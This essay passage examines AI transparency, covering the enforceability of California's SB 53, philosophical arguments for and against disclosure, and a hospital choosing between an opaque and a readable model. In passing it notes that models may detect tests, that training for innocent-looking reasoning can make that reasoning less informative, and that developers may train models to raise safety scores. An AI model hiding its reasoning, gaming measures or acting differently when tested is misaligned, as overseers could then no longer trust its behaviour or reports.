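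Making a company's safety commitments enforceable also gives it a reason to commit to less. Before SB 53, a developer could announce that it would stop training if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and risk only its reputation if it carried on. The state can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so these developers have good reason to replace "we will stop" with "we will consider appropriate measures". A law that set a minimum standard would leave less room to weaken commitments in this way.

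The fines are small. A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. If outsiders would discover one concealed incident in ten, the expected fine for hiding one is $100,000, and delaying the release of an important model could easily cost more. A company caught lying would also lose customers and perhaps face a federal case for deceiving them, but those risks existed before SB 53.

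Defenders of SB 53 can reply that some of the paperwork it requires is new and useful. Developers could previously keep an incident or an internal risk assessment to themselves. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating" transparency. On that view, the law's reports don't have to make anything safer immediately if they help legislators write the next law. The ban on false statements also makes existing disclosures more believable, because a company now takes a legal risk if it exaggerates its precautions. Employees who know that their company isn't following its framework have a protected way to report it.

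This is a reasonable defence of SB 53 as a first step, but only a weak reason to stop there. It depends on officials reading the reports, noticing what is missing and having the power to respond. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, California must publish yearly summaries of incidents and employees' reports from 2027, but they will be anonymous and combined. Readers won't be able to tell which company had the most incidents, although such comparisons seem to have made publishing factory emissions effective. Safety frameworks are also hard to compare, because each company writes its own as an essay in its own words.

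No study seems to have shown yet that any of these laws has reduced harm, which is unsurprising because only California's main duties had begun by November 2026. Even after all three laws are in force, a good study may be hard to do. Staggered starting dates would normally help, but the same few companies fall under all three laws wherever they are based, so there are hardly any similar developers to compare them with. Severe incidents are also rare, and a rise in reported incidents could mean only that companies had begun to report them, as happened with methane.

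Researchers could study whether the laws change what companies disclose by repeating the index with the same 100 questions. Wan and colleagues finished their scoring just before SB 53 took effect, so a new edition could show which answers changed afterwards. Some companies in the index, such as Midjourney, are probably too small to face the law's strictest requirements and could serve as a rough comparison group.

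## Ethical arguments for and against designing for transparency

No study has yet shown that an AI disclosure law reduces harm. How much this matters depends on why someone wants transparency. Someone who wants it only for safety should be willing to drop a rule that doesn't reduce harm, while someone who thinks people have a right to know how a machine affects them could reasonably keep it.

Philosophers call something intrinsically valuable if it is good in itself, and instrumentally valuable if it is good for its results. Most writers on algorithms treat transparency as instrumentally valuable. Muralidharan and Savulescu list the results people hope for: similar treatment of similar cases, AI that deserves trust, and decisions that people can challenge or plan around. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) also describes a view of openness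 as a virtue, a way of practising truthfulness, justice and prudence.

Transparency probably has little intrinsic value. If a factory published a complete and honest record of its emissions where nobody would ever find it, it is hard to see what good that would do. But transparency can have benefits other than safety. Suppose two towns sit beside equally clean factories, and residents of the first can check the emissions while residents of the second have to take the owner's word. Those in the second town are no more likely to fall ill, but they have less control over their own lives. Most of the moral arguments for transparency concern this kind of control.

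### What people owe those they put at risk

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. The right can't be absolute, or nobody could drive a car. In a 2003 paper, he proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A cyclist can accept some danger from delivery vans, for example, because vans also bring her food.

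With one more premise, this becomes an argument for transparency:

1. People may put others at risk only within a fair system that also benefits those others.
2. People who can't find out about a risk or challenge it can't tell whether the system is fair, or correct it if it isn't.
3. Anyone who imposes a risk therefore owes the people exposed to it the means to know about it and contest it.

A critic can reply that a system may be fair even if the people in it can't tell. Most people would rather leave the inspection of bridges and chimneys to a competent regulator than do it themselves. This is a good objection to giving everyone the full technical file. But a regulator can act for people who breathe exhaust fumes only if it can find out what the cars emit, which Volkswagen's software prevented for years. People also need some way to check the regulator. The argument for transparency therefore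 supports only a weaker requirement, that somebody who answers to the people at risk must be able to inspect the technology.

### A right to an explanation

Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, makes a narrower argument about institutions that people can't easily avoid, such as courts and welfare offices. One of her examples is the school system in Washington, D.C., which used a secret and complicated statistical model to help decide which teachers to fire. The teachers couldn't find anyone to explain its ratings. Her argument has four steps:

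1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, and people need explanations to protect it.
3. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
4. People have a right to whatever is necessary to protect a strong interest at a tolerable cost, so they have a right to explanations.

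The third step is the hardest to defend. An explanation may be too simple to help or too detailed to follow. An institution could write a separate explanation for each person, but it would have to collect a lot of data and spend a lot of money.

Vredenburgh replies that knowing the general rule a system follows is often enough. The Australian government used a program to find people who had supposedly claimed too much in benefits. The program treated their income as if they had earned it evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claims benefits. The program would calculate her income as $1,000 in every fortnight. Once she knows that it averages income, she can use her payslips to contest a notice that she was overpaid, without needing an explanation of her particular case.

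People may need help understanding a complicated rule, so Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide free experts who can explain it. Caseworkers used to do this for welfare claimants in Indiana. After the state automated part of the process, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask which signature was missing.

*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. But accurate decisions and a chance to appeal may not be enough without an explanation, because an appeals process is of little use to someone who can't tell whether she has grounds to appeal. Even evidence of a bad decision may not help someone who can't interpret it. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test for a low-skilled job. He was able to make a discrimination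 complaint because his father, a retired lawyer, saw what the score might mean.

### Power that nobody can check

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master stays kind. Pettit concludes that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere in her life without having to answer for it, and he calls this condition domination.

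The argument applies to technology because officials don't have to answer for how they use power if nobody can find out, and an opaque system prevents people from finding out. On this view, officials who rely on such a system dominate the people under it, even if every decision happens to be correct.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk gives an example from March 2025, when the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups and revoke their visas. News reports counted about 1,400 revocations in the first six weeks. The students didn't see the evidence, and the government didn't explain how it was using the tool. Outsiders couldn't tell how many of the decisions had depended on the tool.

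Yet an explanation can increase the power of whoever gives it. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have to change for them to get a different result. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents how to keep their child, which might mean turning up on time for appointments, giving up drinking or moving house. The parents gain a chance of keeping the child, but they have little choice except to obey and can't question whether the advice makes sense, so the agency directs more of their lives than it did when it explained nothing.

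Pettit's remedy for domination is to give people ways to contest decisions, such as courts and elections. Pamuk similarly wants officials to justify the whole system to the public, including why it pursues a particular aim and who gains and loses from it. The argument from domination therefore supports transparency only as part of a way to control power, because people can know how a system works and still be under the control of those who run it.

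### Publishing the goal and the evidence

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, argue that the public can judge an algorithm without understanding its internal workings. Their argument is roughly this:

1. An algorithm's decisions are justified if it pursues worthwhile goals, achieves them well enough, and treats every case by the same rule.
2. The public can't judge this without knowing the goals and the reasons for them, how the maker turned them into something measurable, how well the algorithm performs, and whether its owner applies it consistently.
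3. Makers and owners should therefore publish all of this.

The second item, the translation of a goal into a measure, can hide important choices. Loi and colleagues imagine a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. Its maker trains the system to be as accurate as possible, which treats stopping an innocent fan and admitting a terrorist as equally bad. If there were one terrorist in a crowd of 50,000, a system that let everyone in would be 99.998% accurate. Anyone who learned that accuracy was the measure could object without reading any code.

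An explanation of a single decision can miss discrimination or wrongly suggest it. A bank might truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, while its model uses postcodes in a way that disadvantages her ethnic group. Another bank might use information about race to make its errors more equal between groups, and an explanation that mentioned race would make this look like discrimination.

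The argument offers little to someone who loses out because of a mistake. An applicant refused a loan she would have repaid learns only that the model is right often enough. Loi and colleagues reply that prediction always involves some errors, and that a bank that made an exception for everyone who asked would defeat the purpose of the model. Making an exception for only one person would be unfair to the rest, which they compare to a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery but skips the lottery for the head doctor's son.

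This is a good answer for unavoidable errors, but it doesn't cover errors in the data. If the bank has recorded a stranger's debts under the applicant's name, applying the same rule to everyone doesn't make the refusal just. She needs to see her own record, so publishing the design can't replace the explanations that Vredenburgh wants.

Makers can also publish false evidence. Volkswagen had respectable goals and official limits to measure them by, but it rigged its cars to get excellent test results. The proposal therefore needs independent audits, especially where the maker gains from a good score.

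### People who cannot inspect anything

Carbon dioxide emitted today will still warm the planet centuries from now, when the people who emitted it can no longer be held accountable. People living then can't read a factory's emissions report in time to object. Some of the arguments for transparency therefore barely apply to them directly, since they can't use an explanation to advocate for themselves or go to court to contest a decision made before they were born. In Pettit's terms, the present generation has almost complete power over them, and making that power visible doesn't reduce it.

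In 2007, Hansson and Hélène Hermansson proposed seven questions to ask about any risk, including whether the people exposed have all the relevant information and whether some of them can't be informed or included in the decision. The second question covers future people, who can't take part and so need someone to act for them. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, whose job includes checking whether public bodies consider the long term. Such an official needs at least as much access to the facts as the people at risk would have had.

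Treating future people as victims raises a philosophical difficulty. As Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so different climate policies will lead to different people being born. Someone born in 2150 may owe her existence to the policy that damaged her climate, which makes it odd for her to complain that it made her worse off. But many of the people who will suffer from climate change are already alive, and a child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100.

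For people living in 2150, the case for publishing emissions data rests mostly on whether it reduces emissions. A law that gives today's residents more control but only moves pollution from one power station to another does not help people in 2150. Today's readers of the data may even have opposing interests, since a customer who learns that her cheap electricity is dirty may still prefer to keep paying less.

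Some records will be directly useful to future people. If a company stores carbon dioxide underground, people living above it in 2150 will need to know where it is and how the company sealed the wells. This is a reason to keep such records in a form that will outlast the company.

### Openness and honesty

The philosopher Onora O'Neill gave the best-known moral criticism of transparency in the BBC's Reith Lectures, a yearly series of radio talks. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, begins with Confucius's advice that a ruler who can't keep all three of weapons, food and the people's trust should give up trust last. She then asks whether openness helps people trust the right things.

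Onora O'Neill argues against relying on transparency because people need to know whom to believe, and the main obstacle to this is deception. BBC Radio 4's *Trust and Transparency* (2002) summarises her view that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception. It may even encourage deception, because people have a reason to be evasive when they know others will read what they write. For example, a head teacher may write a bland reference if he expects the pupil to see it. More transparency can therefore leave people with less reason to trust what they read.

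Pamuk cites O'Neill's observation that distrust of public administration grew in the years when officials pursued openness most eagerly. This is weak evidence against transparency, because governments may have become more open in response to distrust. The experiments in which advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest are better evidence.

O'Neill's argument applies mainly to what people choose to say. Satellites can detect an oil company's methane leaks without relying on the company's own account of them. When a technology produces a record that its maker can't edit, openness can limit deception as well as secrecy. Her argument is much stronger against safety reports that companies write about themselves. It also fits the finding that training a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning can make the reasoning less informative, although this can happen without the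 model having a motive like the head teacher's.

### Experts who have to explain themselves

Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks that O'Neill underestimated the problem. Transparency can change what experts do as well as what they say. His argument concerns experts whose work the general public assesses:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to people without their expertise.
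2. Those people often can't understand or assess the experts' real reasons.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that the public can follow.
4. The pressure distorts what experts say and do.

An experienced children's doctor can often see at a glance that a baby is seriously ill, from a combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact that she couldn't fully describe. If she could act only on reasons she could write down for a layperson, she would have to practise more like a beginner.

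Nguyen describes how members of Congress criticised the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds American artists, for supporting plays that sold few tickets. An agency in this position could hide its real reasons for choosing a play, choose the best plays among those likely to sell, or start choosing plays because they would sell. The last response does the most damage because the agency stops using its own judgement of what is good.

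A similar problem affects the US State Department's reports on sex trafficking, which rate countries partly by their arrests and convictions. A country that reduces trafficking by relieving poverty has fewer traffickers to convict, so it appears to be failing.

One remedy is to have experts answer to other experts. This would keep a doctor's judgement intact, but wouldn't satisfy someone who suspects the whole profession. Another is to judge experts by their results and let them choose their methods. Nguyen replies that choosing the right measure of results may itself take expertise. He doesn't conclude that the public should simply trust experts, who can be corrupt or biased. He thinks any arrangement will sacrifice something.

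His argument has less force where the experts' knowledge is incomplete. Nguyen accepts that the builders of COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, have no special understanding of fairness, so outsiders have good reason to examine their choices. The same is true of many safety decisions. A chemical engineer knows better than her neighbours how to run a plant, but not how much danger they should have to live with. Tonnes of sulphur dioxide are also a much better measure of pollution than ticket sales are of art. Published AI safety scores are more vulnerable to his criticism, because developers may begin to train their models to raise their scores.

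### Who has to do the work

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford argue that people can see a system without understanding it or being able to change it. Disclosure can also shift responsibility from the company that causes a risk to the people who suffer from it, because they may then have to find the information, interpret it and protect themselves. People with little money or time are least able to do this.

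Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a case in which information did help people with little power. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs, gave workers no way to warn one another about bad employers. Outsiders built a tool called Turkopticon that let workers review the people who hired them. Workers could then avoid the worst employers, and they began to act together to get better jobs.

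Turkopticon suggests a partial reply to Ananny and Crawford. Information is less of a burden when people can share the work of collecting and interpreting it, or have a union or a free expert to do it for them. But Pamuk warns that such experts gain power over the people they help, since they decide what to simplify and what to leave out. In AI, these experts often work for the companies that built the system, so who pays them matters as much as it did for Gujarat's auditors.

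Even people who understand a system perfectly may disagree about what it should do. Nyrup argues in *Opening the black box* that transparency does not fully solve the problems raised by the values built into AI systems. If a parole board learns that its software treats a wrongful release as ten times worse than a wrongful refusal, it still has to decide whether that ratio is right.

### A double standard for machines

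John Zerilli and colleagues argued in a 2019 paper that many people demand more transparency from machines than from humans. The standard for a decision should depend on what is at stake. A judge's brain is at least as opaque as a neural network. Judges give reasons, but people's accounts of their own decisions are often incomplete or wrong, and can leave out biases they don't know they have. If such reasons are acceptable from a judge, it is unfair to reject a machine because nobody can trace its computations.

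The comparison between people and models misses some differences. A biased judge affects the people in one courtroom, whereas a single model may decide cases throughout a country and make the same mistake in all of them. People can also cross-examine a human witness and have some idea, from their own experience, of what might have misled him, but nobody has much experience of how a neural network goes wrong.

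Zerilli and his colleagues could accept a higher standard for decisions that affect more people, as long as it also applied to a large bureaucracy with a single rulebook. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation meets this condition because it covers both human and automated decisions. Consistency also doesn't settle which standard is right, since one could remove the double standard by expecting more from judges.

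Another reason to ask more of machines than of people is that machines are easier to test. A researcher can give a model the same case 1,000 times and change only the defendant's address. A judge would not agree to this, and would soon realise what the researcher was doing. Some models may also detect the test, which would limit this advantage. But where a test is easy to run and could prevent a serious injustice, it is reasonable to require it even if there is no equivalent for people.

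### Proof without explanation

Medicine offers a strong argument against insisting on explanations. In a 2019 paper, the ethicist Alex John London pointed out that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and scientists didn't discover its main mechanism until the 1970s. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, so in the 1980s doctors gave many patients drugs that suppressed them. In a trial of two of these drugs, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

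London argues that where people understand causes poorly, they should care more about whether careful tests show that a system works than about whether anyone can explain it. London reasons that patients mainly need good results, and that a well-designed test is a more reliable sign of good results than an explanation.

The comparison with drugs is limited because a model's performance can change with different patients or a different X-ray machine, whereas aspirin is the same substance in every hospital. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that models trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on images from other hospitals. They also found that such a model could easily identify which hospital an image came from. It could use this information to predict pneumonia, which was much more common among the patients at one hospital than at another.

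London can reply that this is a reason for each hospital to test the model on its own patients and to keep testing it. That is right, but a test can find only the problems its design allows it to find. Looking inside a model may suggest what to test for.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A machine's log often also contains details of somebody's life. A care robot's log may show when its owner gets up, who visits her and how often she falls. An investigator may need the log after an accident, but the owner's neighbours do not. The privacy argument is that people have a right to control such information, and that publishing it would harm them for the sake of inspecting a machine. Nguyen gives the example of a publicly funded support programme for gay and transgender people that has to open itself to scrutiny by a hostile public.

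The usual reply is to let a few people inspect the record under a duty of confidentiality, or to publish only totals. This protects privacy, but the public has to trust the inspectors. Also, the privacy at stake is that of the owner and her visitors, so the robot's manufacturer shouldn't be able to use it as an excuse for hiding the robot's faults from the owner.

Another argument against transparency is that it can expose trade secrets. A company that spends years developing a model may lose its investment if competitors can copy it, and fewer companies will then build useful models. This is a reason to keep some details from competitors, but a weak reason to keep them from an auditor who has promised not to pass them on. It is weaker still when a court or welfare office uses the model, because the people affected can't choose another provider. Vredenburgh thinks a duty to explain gives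 lawmakers reason to reconsider the legal protection of such secrets. Sometimes an organisation can also keep a rule secret and still show that it applied the rule to everyone, using mathematical proofs of the kind described in work that Loi and colleagues cite.

Information hazards and the danger that transparency could make a race more reckless are also reasons to choose carefully who sees what, but they don't justify denying everyone access.

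### A hospital with two models

Suppose a hospital wants software to warn staff when a patient is about to become dangerously ill. The hospital treats 10,000 patients a year, and 500 of them will deteriorate. One model, a neural network that nobody can read, identifies 450 of the 500. The other, a short list of rules, identifies 400, with the same number of false alarms. If early treatment saves one in five of the patients a model identifies, the opaque model saves ten more lives a year.

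The hospital should first check that the gap is real, since Rudin has argued that readable models often do as well as opaque ones on this kind of data. If it is, ten deaths a year is a lot of harm to accept for readability. Seeing the rules may also not help doctors much at the bedside. In the experiments, people who saw a model's formula corrected its worst mistakes less often.

In the 1990s, American researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. As Rich Caruana and colleagues later described, a neural network was the most accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. A readable model trained on the same data had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. In the records, these patients had died less often because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent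 such patients home. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could read it to check.

Testing the models on more records of the same kind would not have exposed this problem, because the prediction was correct in those records. London's standard of proven accuracy therefore has to require a trial in which doctors use the model and researchers count how many patients survive.

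The choice also depends on how likely a hidden flaw is and how quickly the hospital would notice it. Suppose such a flaw would cause 60 extra deaths in a year, and that doctors would spot it in the readable model before using it. If the flaw could go unnoticed for the whole year, the opaque model is the better choice only when the chance of a flaw is below 10/60, or about 17%. Now suppose the hospital monitors its results closely enough to find the flaw after three months, and then switches models. In that time, the flaw would cause 15 deaths and the better predictions would prevent 2.5. The opaque model is then the better choice if the chance of a flaw is below about 44%. Good monitoring can therefore replace some of the safety that readability provides, though patients would still die before the flaw was found.

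Under Hansson's criterion, patients can accept the risk of the model's errors if they also benefit from it, but the hospital has to check that the errors don't fall mainly on one group. Loi and colleagues would have the hospital publish what the model predicts and why. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used program that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The fault was using cost to measure need, and anyone who knew what the program predicted could have questioned that choice without seeing inside the program.

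Vredenburgh's argument is weaker here than in a welfare office. A patient isn't trying to satisfy a rule in order to count as ill, so she doesn't need to know how to change her score. She still needs a way to correct her record if it contains someone else's test results. She also knows, better than any model could estimate, how much pain she would accept for a longer life, so the doctor should explain the options to her even if nobody can explain the prediction.

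If the hospital instead used the same model to decide who gets the last bed in intensive care, a patient could lose something she has a claim to. She or her family would have good reason to ask which rule put her second, and if nobody could read the model, the decision would be very hard to challenge. The readable model is probably the better choice in that case, unless using it would lead to many more deaths. For the warning system, the hospital should use the opaque model if it has done well in a trial on similar patients, and should then keep checking the results for each group of patients.
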